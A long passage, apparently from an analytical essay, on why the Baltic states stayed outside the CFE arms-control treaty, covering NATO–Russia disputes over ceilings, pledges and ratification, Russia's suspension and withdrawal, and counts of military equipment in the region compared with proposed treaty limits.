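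The Duma had accepted much of the Baltic argument by the end of 2002. In a statement on 24 December, it acknowledged that some of the countries NATO had invited wanted to join the adapted treaty. It blamed the delay on NATO members, especially the United States and Turkey. Dunay found this more logical than pressing countries that had already said they were ready to join.

### The group ceilings

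Half of the Kremlin's reasons for suspending its participation in the treaty in 2007 concerned the original ceilings on the weapons each group of states could hold. The Baltic states did not affect the group totals because they had no allowances under the treaty. Russia's claim that the western group had exceeded its ceilings depended on counting Poland and the other five former Warsaw Pact countries in that group.

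The wording of the 1990 treaty partly supports this. It describes the western group as states that had signed or acceded to the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 or an earlier Western alliance, and Poland acceded to the 1949 treaty in 1999. But Poland had also signed the Warsaw Pact, which is how the treaty describes the eastern group. TheText then lists each group's members by name, with Poland in the eastern one, and no article requires a country to move when it changes alliance. The better reading seems to be that Poland stayed in the eastern group, and on that reading NATO's enlargement broke no limit.

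Russia's stronger argument was that the groups no longer made sense. By 2007 the ceiling for the western group left out ten of NATO's 26 members, so it could not measure the balance between NATO and Russia. But the adapted treaty that Russia wanted NATO governments to ratify would have allowed the enlarged alliance more tanks than the old group ceiling did. The group ceilings were therefore useful to Russia mainly for pressing those governments to ratify it.

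Other items on the 2007 list also look like bargaining. Ivanov had conceded in 2004 that bases in Bulgaria and Romania might have a purpose unrelated to Russia, but three years later the Kremlin cited planned American forces there as a reason for suspending the treaty. It also blamed four Central European countries for not adjusting territorial ceilings that would have no legal effect until the adapted treaty entered into force.

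### What is a "substantial" force?

NATO's main answer to the black hole was a promise to defend its members by making their forces work together and being ready to reinforce them, rather than by "additional permanent stationing of substantial combat forces". It made this promise on 14 March 1997, before it had invited any new members, and repeated it that May in the NATO-Russia Founding Act, a political agreement with no legal force. A further statement in December 1998 specified that the promise covered ground and air forces.

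The promise dated from the first enlargement, so Russia could ask whether it would apply to the Estonian border as well as the Polish one. NATO and Russia reaffirmed the promise at their summit in Rome in May 2002. NATO gave its most direct answer on 15 October, three months after Russia had raised its concerns in the Joint Consultative Group. The American delegate, speaking for the alliance, told the group that the promise applied to all current and future members. According to Lachowski, this covered both the promise about conventional forces and a similar one about nuclear weapons.

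The exact meaning of NATO's pledge in the Founding Act mattered much more in Estonia than in Poland, where a treaty also limited and counted equipment. In Estonia the pledge was the only restraint on allied forces. The Act does not define "substantial" combat forces. The adapted treaty contained possible measures, such as the 153 tanks allowed in a basic temporary deployment, but the pledge does not refer to them or specify whether to count each country separately. If the United States had based 153 tanks in each of the three Baltic states, NATO could have called them three modest deployments, while Russia could have objected to a single force of 459 tanks near Pskov.

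"Permanent" raises a similar difficulty. If 150 tanks stayed in Latvia for years while their crews were replaced every six months, NATO could say that no unit was there permanently, and Russia could reply that the tanks were. The air patrols raised this question on a small scale, because allies took turns sending aircraft for a few months at a time but the patrols never stopped. It would be difficult to call four fighters substantial, so it mattered little whether they were permanent.

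Russia could complain to the NATO-Russia Council that NATO had broken its pledge in the Founding Act, but the two sides had no agreed numerical limit and no inspections to settle the matter. Under a treaty ceiling of 200 tanks, by contrast, an inspector who counted 210 could establish a violation. The pledge also applied only "in the current and foreseeable security environment", and NATO could decide for itself when that environment had changed.

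Russia was therefore right that the promise could not replace binding limits. SIPRI reported that before the 2004 enlargement Russia was seeking an international legal solution, but discussion of possible constraints on the new members had not begun. Ivanov's proposal for permanent monitors would have provided some verification, but it went beyond what the CFE Treaty gave any member, since treaty inspectors come only for short visits. The pledge's vagueness suited NATO, which had sought to keep its operational flexibility throughout the 1997–1999 negotiations.

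Russia's position on political promises was inconsistent. In February 2003, objecting to reports of American bases in Poland, its Foreign Ministry said that a whole set of political commitments was "an integral part of the adapted CFE Treaty". A year later in Munich, Ivanov said that Russia's withdrawals from Georgia and Moldova did not have "the slightest relationship" to the adapted treaty. Its preamble takes note of the 1999 statements and calls them political commitments, which does not make them binding treaty obligations. Russia's promise about Kaliningrad and Pskov was as vague as NATO's.

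NATO was more consistent, because it expected both sides to keep their political promises. But when it doubted Russia's promises about Georgia and Moldova, it refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia had acted on them. Russia had the same reason to want more than an assurance about the Baltic states.

### Later readings of the dispute

Royce, a researcher at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, argues in a Russian study building on his 2024 English article that Russia opposed Baltic membership in NATO clearly and consistently, and that the United States understood this and went ahead anyway. He scored 68 Russian statements on NATO's enlargement, made between 2000 and 2006, from hostile to relaxed, and found fairly strong opposition overall. Putin made most of the early statements. Royce thinks the milder statements reflect Russia's growing recognition that protest was useless.

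If Royce is right, Baltic accession to the CFE Treaty would have removed one of Russia's complaints without ending the quarrel. That fits Ivanov's remarks of April 2004 better than those of December 2002, when he said that the treaty was his only concern. Royce also concludes that military force is the only viable way to resist NATO's enlargement, but the history of the CFE Treaty does not support this. Although Russian diplomats failed to keep Poland out of NATO, in 1999 they obtained promises to freeze and lower the ceilings on forces there.

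Western officials now commonly argue that Russia itself ended the conditions on which NATO's promise depended. In May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, NATO's deputy secretary general, Mircea Geoana, said that Russia had emptied the Founding Act of its content and that the alliance was free to strengthen its eastern defences. In May 2025 Germany formally inaugurated a brigade that it is stationing permanently in Lithuania. On the Western reading, this does not break the 1997 pledge, because the security environment the pledge referred to no longer exists. The argument is fair, but it also confirms what Russia had said, that the pledge would restrain NATO only as long as NATO thought it should.

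## Why did no outside state ever join?

The Baltic states and Slovenia could join the CFE Treaty only in its adapted form, which never entered into force. A week before the four countries joined NATO in 2004, a British minister told Parliament that the allies would not ratify the adapted treaty until Russia had kept its promises on Georgia and Moldova, according to Hansard's *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty*.

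### Twenty-six missing ratifications

All 30 signatories had to ratify the adapted treaty. NTI, an American organisation that keeps records of arms control agreements, lists only Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia as having completed ratification. Ukraine also ratified it, but never deposited its ratification document with the Netherlands. The other 26 signatories were the 22 NATO members that belonged to the treaty, along with Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova.

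In 1999 Russia agreed in Istanbul to withdraw its forces from Moldova and reduce those in Georgia. By 2007 it had carried out a large part of these promises, known as the Istanbul commitments. SIPRI records a 2005 agreement to close the Russian bases in Georgia during 2008, and most of the troops left early. The remaining dispute was over the Gudauta base in Abkhazia, a separatist region of Georgia, and the Russian troops in Transnistria, a separatist region of Moldova.

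Russia said that making ratification depend on these promises was artificial, and it had a reasonable legal argument, since the promises were political and not legally binding. Russia also said it had kept every promise about tanks and other equipment limited by the treaty, and that only bases and personnel remained. In June 2007 Yevgeny Buzhinsky, the Russian general responsible for treaties at the Defence Ministry, went further, saying that Boris Yeltsin had "never signed any papers on the matter" and that Russia had promised only to start negotiating a future withdrawal.

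NATO's best answer was the adapted treaty's rule that foreign forces need the host's consent. If NATO governments had ratified the treaty while Russian troops stayed in Moldova against its wishes, they would have brought this rule into force when Russia was already breaking it. Wilcox's study of Russian policy, *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2020), which is based largely on Russian sources, adds that without the Istanbul commitments there would probably have been no adapted treaty to sign in 1999.

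### Who could have ended the deadlock?

| Obstacle | Who could have removed it | Likely price |
|---|---|---|
| Russian troops stayed in Georgia and Moldova without consent | Russia | Less influence over both countries |
| NATO's members would not ratify while the troops stayed | The 22 NATO governments, each for itself | Their main means of pressing Russia to leave |
| Georgia and Moldova had not ratified | Georgia and Moldova | The same means of pressure, which they needed more |
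| Outsiders could not join before the treaty was in force | All 30 signatories, by applying it provisionally | For NATO, giving Russia most of the benefits of ratification before it withdrew |
| The Baltic states had not said what ceilings they would accept | Each Baltic government | A weaker position in later negotiations |

Even if all 22 NATO governments had ratified the adapted treaty in 2005, Georgia could have kept it out of force by itself, and it had good reason to do so while Russian troops remained at Gudauta. Most accounts of the deadlock concentrate instead on NATO's refusal to ratify. To bring the treaty into force, NATO would have had to give up its own condition for ratifying and then persuade Georgia to give up the same one.

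The Baltic governments' own obstacle was the easiest to remove, but removing it would have achieved the least. They had already promised to apply to join when they could, as the Arms Control Association reports, and Slovenia had done the same. If Estonia had also announced a ceiling of 200 tanks, Russia would have had less to complain about, but the treaty would have been no closer to entering into force.

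Russia was in the best position to move first. If it had withdrawn from Gudauta and Transnistria, NATO governments, Georgia and Moldova would have had no stated reason to delay ratification. This would have been risky because Russia could not easily have reversed the withdrawal if some of the parliaments then failed to ratify. It would still have had to negotiate the Baltic ceilings afterwards.

### The conference of June 2007

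In 2006 Russia proposed bringing the adapted treaty into force before the end of 2007, and NATO's members refused because Russian troops were still in Georgia and Moldova. On 28 May 2007 Russia asked for an extraordinary conference of the treaty's members, which met in Vienna from 12 to 15 June. Wilcox lists the measures that Russia said would restore the treaty:

- Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania would "return" to the treaty.
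- NATO would lower its permitted and actual levels of equipment to offset its two enlargements.
- The members would take a political decision to abolish the flank limits on Russian territory.
- They would agree on what "substantial" forces meant and show restraint until they did.
- The adapted treaty would enter into force, or at least apply provisionally, by 1 July 2008.
- The members would work out terms for admitting new states and modernise the treaty further.

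The word "return" was questionable because the Baltic states had never been parties. The list also left out Slovenia, which was outside the treaty but far from Russia.

NATO's members would promise only to discuss these proposals after the adapted treaty entered into force. Russia would therefore have had to complete its withdrawal and then wait for 26 ratifications before it could negotiate the flank limits or NATO's ceilings. The conference ended without an agreed document.

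A better offer on the Baltic states probably would not have changed the result. Wilcox thinks that by late March or early April Russia had already decided to suspend the treaty, and that it called the conference partly to show it had tried everything else. In December the Russian delegate, Mikhail Ulyanov, confirmed that preparations had begun in April. However, the decision was reversible, and the Russian law on suspension allowed the president to resume participation. NATO could therefore still have changed Russia's mind, but probably only by making concessions on the flank limits as well.

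### Two possible shortcuts

Russia's proposal to apply the adapted treaty provisionally could have avoided the wait for ratification. If the members had included Article XVIII, Estonia might have been able to apply to join in the summer of 2008. But Russia would also have received the new system of ceilings without leaving Gudauta or Transnistria. NATO's members were withholding ratification to prevent that, so they had little reason to accept the proposal.

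A separate protocol on the Baltic states would have been narrower. NATO's members could have promised to count their own tanks in Estonia against their treaty limits, without Estonia having to join. The Soviet undertaking of 1991 was a precedent for this, but none of the official proposals that Wilcox describes was for a separate protocol.

Each side had reasons not to propose separate limits for the Baltic region. NATO would have resolved one of Russia's better complaints while Russian troops stayed in Georgia. Estonia would have had limits on the allied forces that might defend it, but no seat at the treaty's meetings in Vienna and no right to inspect Russian forces in Pskov. Russia would still have been bound by the flank limits and would have received no compensation for NATO's enlargement. Analysts later took an interest in the idea. *Sub-Regional Arms Control for the Baltics* (Richter,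 2016) examined what such limits could achieve, but by then Russia had stopped taking part in the treaty altogether.

### The parallel actions package

On 14 July 2007, Putin signed a decree that would suspend Russia's participation in the treaty after 150 days. The United States then offered a compromise, which it presented to the Joint Consultative Group on 10 September. NATO's members would move towards ratifying the adapted treaty by the spring of 2008 while Russia completed its withdrawals from Georgia and Moldova, so neither side would have to act first. The three Baltic states and Slovenia joined the treaty's 30 members at meetings in Germany and France to discuss the compromise.

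The package offered the four outsiders a route into the treaty but no agreed terms of entry. NATO's *NAC Statement on CFE*, issued on 28 March 2008, says that entry into force would allow new states to join, "which the Alliance supports". The Jamestown Foundation read this as offering Russia the prospect of Baltic accession to the treaty. Even if every party had ratified by the spring, Estonia could only have applied to join at that point.

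NATO said it had taken "careful note" of Russia's concerns about the flank limits and the levels of NATO's equipment, and it claimed that the package addressed all of them. Russia disagreed, complaining in a reply published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, that it was expected to take concrete steps in exchange for "rather abstract promises" to consider its concerns at some indefinite time.

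Russia's criticism was fair when applied to the Baltic states. If Russian troops left Gudauta, anyone could see they had gone, whereas a Baltic promise to apply would only begin a negotiation. The Baltic governments could have made their offer more concrete by including proposed ceilings.

The United States also could not guarantee that its NATO allies would ratify the adapted treaty. An American diplomatic cable from 2008, published by WikiLeaks as *cable 08USNATO171*, reports that Romania wanted specific dates for Russia's withdrawal from Moldova before it could ratify. If the cable is genuine, Romania could have held up the treaty even after the larger allies were satisfied.

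The negotiators failed to agree before the suspension took effect on 12 December 2007. According to Wilcox, the unresolved issues were the Istanbul commitments and Russia's demand to end the flank limits. Baltic accession was easier, since both sides wanted it and disagreed mainly about timing and terms.

The talks continued into 2008 with little progress. In May the chief of the Russian General Staff, Yuri Baluyevsky, suggested that Russia might end its suspension if the members abolished the separate flank limits and treated all of European Russia as a single flank. He said this was not yet an official proposal, and Russia did not pursue the idea.

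The war between Russia and Georgia in August 2008 ended the negotiations and made the dispute over Russia's base at Gudauta, in Abkhazia, much harder to settle. Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, both separatist regions of Georgia, as independent states. It could now claim that Abkhazia consented to the base, while Georgia and NATO's members still regarded Abkhazia as Georgian territory. Wilcox points out that Russia also created its own gap in the treaty's coverage by moving heavy weapons into the two regions without declaring them or admitting inspectors. Unlike Estonia, these regions were legally inside the treaty's area.

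### The talks of 2010 and 2011

Russia proposed its own package in May 2009, with a sequence of steps meant to leave less room for interpretation than NATO's. Russia called abolishing the flank limits an absolutely necessary precondition, so the central disagreement remained.

In June 2010 NATO's members proposed a new approach, in which governments would first agree on a short framework of principles and then negotiate the details in 2011. The talks included the treaty's 30 members and the six NATO countries outside it, two of which were Albania and Croatia, by then also in NATO. Estonia could therefore discuss the framework with the treaty's members instead of waiting for them to finish and then applying to join.

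After about 15 rounds of talks, every government except Russia's had accepted a framework. The talks ended in May 2011 over Georgia. Ulyanov later explained that Russia had objected to two conditions. The framework would have required a host country's consent to foreign forces "within internationally recognized borders", so Russia would have needed Georgia's consent for its bases in Abkhazia and South Ossetia. NATO's members also wanted Russia to share military data during the negotiations, although it had suspended its reporting in 2007.

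An American official told Wilcox that he doubted how seriously the Russian delegation had taken the talks, and that it raised missile defence and NATO's enlargement more as debating points than as problems to solve. Ulyanov instead blamed the two conditions and implied that the choice of chief American negotiator had not helped. They disagreed about Russia's motives, but neither said the talks failed because the Baltic states were outside the treaty. Russia still wanted the Baltic states and Slovenia to take part in a new arrangement, as its defence minister had said in September 2010, and all four were already taking part in the talks.

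### From suspension to withdrawal

Russia's legal basis for the 2007 suspension was weak because the treaty allows a member to withdraw but does not mention suspension. Anatoly Antonov, who led the Russian delegation at the June conference, argued that the right to withdraw included the right to take a less drastic step such as suspension. Foreign Ministry lawyers also found a precedent in 1870, when Russia rejected restrictions imposed on it after the Crimean War.

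On 12 December 2007, Russia stopped providing detailed data and accepting inspections, and no longer considered itself bound by the treaty's limits. Estonia therefore no longer benefited from the limits on the Leningrad Military District.

Russia lost little from the suspension at first, because NATO members kept sending it their data. On 22 November 2011 the United States announced that it, its allies in the treaty, Georgia and Moldova would stop meeting certain obligations towards Russia, including exchanging data. The United States said it would continue to observe the numerical limits.

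Russia left the Joint Consultative Group on 11 March 2015, a day after announcing that it would. Its delegate said the meetings now consisted of reading out the agenda and adjourning. Belarus agreed to look after Russia's interests in the group. Antonov, by then deputy defence minister, said that "in legal terms we remain in the treaty".

Russia completed its formal withdrawal from the treaty on 7 November 2023. TRT World's *NATO formally suspends Cold War-era security treaty after Russia pullout* reports that the Russian Foreign Ministry cited developments in Ukraine and NATO's recent expansion. The article does not name Finland or Sweden, but the ministry almost certainly meant one or both, since Finland had joined NATO that April and Sweden's application was pending.

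The same day, NATO announced that its members in the treaty would suspend its operation for as long as necessary. It said that observing the treaty while Russia did not "would be unsustainable". NTI dates NATO's suspension to 7 December 2023, but the presidents of Poland and Turkey signed their countries' suspensions later, on 29 March and 5 April 2024.

Belarus suspended its participation in the treaty by a decree of 24 May 2024, according to TRT World's *Belarus suspends participation in European military treaty*. Kazakhstan and Ukraine suspended the treaty in 2025, apparently leaving Armenia and Azerbaijan as the only parties that had neither suspended it nor withdrawn.

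By late September 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky had also suspended the 1996 Flank Document for Ukraine. The document limited Ukraine to 400 tanks, 400 armoured vehicles and 350 artillery pieces in the Odesa region, according to *Zelenski suspendă prevederile tratatului internațional din 1996 care limita numărul de tancuri*, by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Russia had by then been fighting a full-scale war against Ukraine for more than four years.

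### How much did the Baltic gap contribute?

The Baltic states joined NATO in March 2004, and Russia ratified the adapted treaty that summer even though the three states were outside it. Their absence was therefore not enough on its own to turn Russia against the treaty. Their legal position had not changed when Russia suspended its participation three years later.

Russia had become richer and more confident in the meantime. Wilcox notes that it had paid off the Soviet Union's debts and that in early 2007 it adopted a seven-year rearmament plan worth about $200 billion. The United States was planning bases in Bulgaria and Romania and missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. Russia had also waited another three years for NATO's members to ratify, and Wilcox thinks that by the spring of 2007 it no longer expected them to. Russia therefore had little hope that the Baltic states would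 ever come under the treaty's limits.

Of Russia's complaints, the one about the flank limits best explains why it wanted to be free of the treaty. Russia had already found these limits hard to observe during the second war in Chechnya. Dunay (2002), in *The CFE Process after the Second Review Conference of the Treaty*, reports that in October 1999 Russia had 3,534 armoured combat vehicles in the flank area, 1,394 more than the limit the members had agreed that March. It was also over the limit by 193 tanks and 305 artillery pieces. The flank limits were Baluyevsky's first specific complaint when he spoke to the Russian parliament in November 2007.

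The suspension removed those limits at once but did not solve the Baltic problem. In December Russia sent two motorised rifle brigades to the North Caucasus, and a Defence Ministry source said the move did not comply with the flank rules. Wilcox is more cautious, because whether the brigades broke the limits depended on how much equipment they had.

Inspections were another reason for Russia to leave. Baluyevsky complained that NATO countries carried out 46 a year on Russian territory. Pavel Felgenhauer, a Russian military analyst whom Wilcox cites, thinks the treaty's real purpose was inspections and data exchange. He notes that Russia ended them less than nine months before it invaded Georgia.

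Andrei Illarionov, a former adviser to Putin, regards Russia's suspension of the treaty as preparation for its war with Georgia. He argues that Putin used missile defence as a pretext, since the United States had not yet built any part of the planned system in Europe. Wilcox finds the evidence circumstantial and replies that Putin gave several reasons connected with the treaty. Russia had also shown little concern for its treaty obligations around Georgia before 2007, so it hardly needed to suspend them before the war.

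Missile defence added to the quarrel, and Wilcox suggests that Russia may have hoped to use the treaty to divide the United States from some of its allies. But the treaty did not limit missile defences, and they were not among the six reasons Russia gave in 2007. Those reasons did include the bases in Bulgaria and Romania, but both countries belonged to the treaty, so it already limited the ground forces that could be there.

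Analysts disagree about which cause mattered most. Wilcox thinks the main cause was Russia's wish to dominate its neighbours, especially through its armed forces in places such as Georgia, although he also gives weight to NATO's enlargement. A 2022 summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, emphasises Russia's failure to withdraw from Georgia and Moldova. According to Wilcox, Wolfgang Zellner thought NATO had burdened the treaty with regional disputes over Georgia and Moldova, and Russia had done the same over the flank.

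The Baltic gap is more prominent in Richter's description of the Russian view. He reports that Russia believed the 2004 enlargement had created an area near St Petersburg where NATO could build up forces without legal limits. He mentions this before the American bases and missile defence. But the events he calls breaking points in Russia's relations with the West all date from 2008: Western recognition of Kosovo, NATO's offer of eventual membership to Ukraine and Georgia, and the war in Georgia.

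The Istanbul dispute mattered most for the outsiders because it kept the adapted treaty out of force, so they could not join. It also turned the Baltic gap from a temporary problem into an indefinite one, which gave Russia a better argument for leaving. If the three Baltic states had joined the treaty in 1992, Russia would probably still have suspended it. Its 2007 list would have had five reasons instead of six, and it would still have objected to the flank limits. If Russia and NATO had settled the Istanbul dispute in 2005, the Baltic states would probably have applied soon afterwards. Russia might then have stayed in the treaty longer, since it had been willing to ratify the adapted version in 2004 even with the flank limits.

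## How much military equipment did the gap ever hold?

There was very little heavy equipment in the Baltic states for most of the time they were outside the treaty. For ten years after they joined NATO in 2004, their allies kept only four fighter aircraft there. *Assessing the Conventional Force Imbalance in Europe*, a study by Boston, Johnson and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, puts the number of allied tanks there in 2017 at 42. Russia had 757 tanks in active units in the military district across the border. Germany began to station a permanent brigade in Lithuania only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

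### The count of 2002

Two years before the Baltic states joined NATO, Lachowski listed the equipment on both sides of the border in all five of the treaty's categories.

| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Combat aircraft | Attack helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia (January 2001) | no figure | 23 | 18 | no figure | no figure |
| Latvia (January 2002) | 3 | no figure | 54 | no figure | no figure |
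| Lithuania (January 2002) | no figure | 53 | 42 | no figure | no figure |
| Russia, Leningrad Military District | 320 | 103 | 690 | 18 | 52 |
| Russia, Kaliningrad | 811 | 865 | 345 | 18 | 16 |

The Baltic figures are official ones that the three governments reported under the Vienna Document. The Russian figures come from *The Military Balance*, a yearly handbook by the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

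The missing Baltic figures are probably zero or close to it. Boston and colleagues say the three countries had no main battle tanks in 2017, and their air forces had no real combat aircraft in 2016. On the figures given, the Baltic states had 193 heavy ground weapons in total and Russia had 3,134 in the two neighbouring areas, about 16 times as many. Nearly two-thirds of the Russian weapons were in Kaliningrad, which is about a third of the size of Estonia. Lachowski calls the Leningrad district the least militarised in Russia.

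Baltic territory had held far more equipment when it first left the treaty's area. The Soviet forces still there, which had 777 tanks in November 1990, probably had the largest arsenal ever in the gap.

### 2004 to 2014: four fighters

*Strengthening the Strategic Balance in the Baltic Sea Area* (Stoicescu and Praks, 2016), a report sponsored by the Estonian parliament's defence committee, describes the allied presence as "almost non-existent" for a decade after the Baltic states joined NATO. This presence consisted of the four fighters that patrolled Baltic airspace. After the war in Georgia in 2008, NATO slowly began to consider what defending the region would require, and held some small exercises there.

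Meanwhile, the forces that could have filled the gap were shrinking. The treaty would have let the United States put any number of tanks in Estonia, but the number it had in Germany fell from about 5,000 in 1990 to none by 2014, after it closed its last two heavy brigades there in 2012 and 2013. Poland's tank fleet fell from about 1,700 when it joined NATO to just under 1,000 in 2016, and about three-quarters of those were obsolete. Germany had 244 active tanks by 2017, of which fewer than 100 were reported ready for duty.

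Russia's forces were also shrinking, but more slowly. Boston and colleagues compare Russia's ground troops with those of the NATO countries best placed to fight in northern and central Europe. Between 2005 and 2016, the NATO total fell by 40 percent, from 660,304 to 397,947, and the Russian total by 13 percent, from 404,500 to 350,000. The Polish Institute of International Affairs reported in *Trends in Force Posture in Europe* (2017) that Russia was disposing of large quantities of old equipment while rebuilding the forces it would need for a major conventional war.

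This rebuilding does not seem to have brought a large increase in Russian equipment near the Baltic border. Richter wrote in 2016 that Western fears were based on Russia's intentions, its improved ability to intervene quickly and its sudden exercises, not on any Russian build-up in the region beyond 2004 levels.

### 2014 to 2017: companies in rotation

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States began sending company-sized units to Poland and each of the Baltic states for training. Other allies sent small contingents for shorter periods. Boston and colleagues count about 14 tanks in a tank company, so the three Baltic states would have held only about 42 American tanks even if every American company there had been a tank company.

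The United States also placed 250 armoured vehicles in Europe for a 5,000-strong brigade that could fly in without bringing its own. It spread them across the Baltic states, Poland, Romania, Bulgaria and Germany, so only some of them were in the gap. Stoicescu and Praks mention a storage site in Lithuania that held equipment for training and exercises.

A count of the equipment based in the Baltic states excludes equipment that only passed through them. Richter reports about 270 NATO exercises in 2015, half of them meant to reassure the eastern allies. Russia also held many exercises, some without the usual 42 days' notice, and American sources put the largest at up to 150,000 personnel. NATO intercepted Russian aircraft 400 times in 2014, four times as often as in 2013. Russia recorded more than 3,000 flights by NATO aircraft near its borders in 2014, twice as many as in 2013.

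In 2016 the Baltic armies were still small and light. Estonia had one battalion of full-time soldiers and relied on reservists for the rest of its army. Latvia had one light brigade, while Lithuania had one partly mechanised brigade and was forming another. Together the three countries were spending a little less than €1.4 billion a year on defence. They were buying heavier equipment, including infantry fighting vehicles for Estonia and self-propelled guns for Lithuania, but much of it had not yet arrived.

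An earlier RAND study, which Richter summarises, estimated that Russia could assemble 25 battalions for an attack at short notice, against 20 from the Baltic states and the American and British units assigned to help them. The defenders had little armour or heavy artillery, and the study concluded that Russia could take Riga and Tallinn within three days. Richter accepts that Russia had the military potential for a surprise attack but sees no convincing reason for it to start a war with the whole alliance for such a small gain.

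### 2017 to 2022: battlegroups

In 2017 NATO deployed a multinational battlegroup in each of the Baltic states and another in Poland. *Dilemmas of Arms Control* (Kacprzyk and Kulesa, 2020) points out that these countries were hosting allied combat forces "for the first time in history". The three Baltic battlegroups had about 4,350 soldiers in combat units, and the Baltic armies had 18,600.

The estimate of 42 allied tanks assumes one tank company in each battlegroup. Boston and colleagues often give a figure of 129, which includes 87 tanks from an American armoured brigade that would have had to come from Poland. Their comparison below shows what NATO might have had in the Baltic states in the first weeks of a war if that brigade and a lighter American one had arrived.

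| 2017 | NATO in the Baltic states, with two American brigades sent in | Russia's Western Military District, without Kaliningrad |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 129 | 757 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 280 | 1,276 |
| Self-propelled howitzers | 32 | 342 |
| Rocket artillery | 0 | 270 |
| Soldiers in combat units | 31,813 | 78,000 |

Russia had about six tanks in the district for every allied tank in the Baltic states, or 18 without the American brigades.

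These Russian figures cannot be compared directly with those of 2002. In 2010 Russia merged the Leningrad district into the much larger Western Military District, which also covered the Moscow area and part of the border with Ukraine. The 2017 figures include only active units and omit Kaliningrad, where most of the Russian tanks near the Baltic states had been in 2002. Between 2013 and 2017 Russia strengthened the district by expanding two brigades near Moscow into small divisions, moving in two mechanised brigades from central Russia and forming a new tank brigade. But many of these forces were closer to Ukraine than to Estonia.

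NATO's members, however, had the advantage in the air, with 5,457 modern combat aircraft worldwide to Russia's 1,251. Few of NATO's aircraft were in the Baltic states. Many could have reached them within days, but Russian air defences would have made operating there dangerous.

### 2022 to 2026: more plans than equipment

Germany formally inaugurated its brigade in Lithuania in May 2025, but a brigade can be inaugurated long before it has all its tanks. That August, RANE, an American risk-analysis firm, still described the German force as a battlegroup. In *Russian Threats to NATO's Eastern Flank*, Rosenbach, Giannone and colleagues (February 2026) described the allied troops in the region as a few thousand soldiers in battlegroups and judged that they lacked the numbers and equipment to hold out alone against a full-scale Russian attack.

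The Baltic governments also plan to have larger forces than they have now. Lithuania has re-established a division with three brigades and ordered German Leopard 2 tanks, and all three countries have bought or ordered American rocket launchers. RANE lists armoured vehicles, ammunition and medium-range air defences among their priorities for the next few years, with long-range weapons and drones to follow. In 2025 Estonia planned to raise defence spending from 3 to 5 percent of national income by 2026, and Lithuania aimed for as much as 6 percent. A tank battalion funded in 2026 may not be ready for several years.

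Finland's entry into NATO in April 2023 added more equipment to NATO territory outside the treaty than any deployment in the Baltic states had. According to RANE, Finland has more artillery than France and Germany combined. Finland already owned this artillery, so joining did not itself increase the number of guns Russia faced.

The war in Ukraine drew away much of the Russian force that had once faced the Baltic states. Early in the war, Ukraine largely destroyed the 11th Army Corps, the main ground force based in Kaliningrad, according to the Quincy Institute's *A US Framework for Baltic Security and Russia Policy*. It is uncertain how many of the 811 tanks Kaliningrad had in 2002 are left. Russia still has Iskander missiles and advanced air defences in the region, but neither belongs to the treaty's five categories.

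The Quincy Institute favours a smaller American role in Europe, so it has a reason to emphasise Russia's weakness. It cites an estimate that Russia will need at least five to ten years after the war to rebuild its forces. Rosenbach and colleagues want Europe to rearm, but they also think Russia would need about a decade to prepare a large offensive. The two sources differ over smaller attacks, which Rosenbach and colleagues believe Russia could mount much sooner.

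NATO was therefore planning its largest deployments in the Baltic states while Russia's ground forces nearby were unusually weak. Russia can cite this as evidence that NATO is doing more than responding to the forces across the border. NATO's members can reply that a brigade takes years to establish and that they have to prepare for the army Russia will have after the war.

### Would these forces have fitted under the proposed ceilings?

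The ceilings Bolving proposed in 2001 would have allowed Estonia and Latvia each to have up to 200 tanks, 250 armoured combat vehicles and 400 artillery pieces on their territory, including both domestic and foreign equipment. Lithuania's limits would have been 250, 300 and 500.

The battlegroups of 2017 would almost certainly have fitted within the limits. Each had about 14 tanks, and the host countries had none. Estonia had reported 23 armoured combat vehicles in 2001, and even after its later purchases, a battlegroup of about 1,450 soldiers would have needed well over 100 to reach the limit. All 129 tanks in the RAND comparison could have been stationed in Estonia without exceeding its tank ceiling.

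Armoured combat vehicles would have reached their limit sooner than tanks, since the treaty counts ordinary troop carriers as well as infantry fighting vehicles. Modern brigades also have fewer tanks than the adapted treaty allowed for. Lachowski describes the adapted treaty's basic temporary deployment of 153 tanks as the equivalent of a brigade, but the American armoured brigade of 2017 had only 87.

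If both American brigades had gone to Estonia with 241 armoured combat vehicles each, the number in a basic deployment, the total there would have been at least 505, including Estonia's own 23. A basic temporary deployment would have allowed at most 491. Estonia could have accepted both brigades only as an exceptional deployment, which had a limit of 973. If it had joined the treaty as a flank country, it would not have had that option, and the deployment would have broken the treaty.

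The German brigade in Lithuania is harder to assess because both it and the Lithuanian army are still growing. The following table assumes that the brigade will eventually have the 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery pieces of the treaty's basic deployment, which is probably too many tanks.

| German brigade in Lithuania, with | Total tanks (limit 250) | Total armoured combat vehicles (limit 300) | Total artillery (limit 500) | Result |
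|---|---|---|---|---|
| the Lithuanian equipment of 2002 | 153 | 294 | 182 | Fits permanently |
| a Lithuanian army at its full national ceilings | 353 | 491 | 540 | Fits only as a temporary deployment |

In 2002 Lithuania could have hosted the whole brigade permanently with room for six more armoured combat vehicles. It now has mechanised infantry and wants three brigades of its own, so it would probably exceed the limit of 300. Germany could not have got around the limit by declaring the deployment temporary, because it describes the brigade as permanent. Lithuania would have had to keep fewer vehicles of its own or find another member willing to give up part of its allowance.

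Rocket artillery would have caused no such difficulty. If the three Baltic states had evenly divided as many launchers as Russia's Western Military District had in 2017, each would have received 90. Together with the guns reported in 2001 and 2002, Estonia would have had 108 artillery pieces, Latvia 144 and Lithuania 132, all far below the limits. But the treaty counts launchers regardless of range, so a modern launcher that can hit a distant airfield counts the same as an old mortar.

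The proposed ceilings would have been tighter for the force that the earlier RAND study recommended: seven brigades, three of them heavy, available in the region at short notice to deter Russia. With one heavy brigade in each country, the tanks would have stayed within the ceilings. However, those three brigades would have had up to 723 of the 800 armoured combat vehicles allowed across the three countries, leaving 77 for the other four brigades. NATO could have sent the full force as a temporary reinforcement during a crisis, but probably could not have kept it there.

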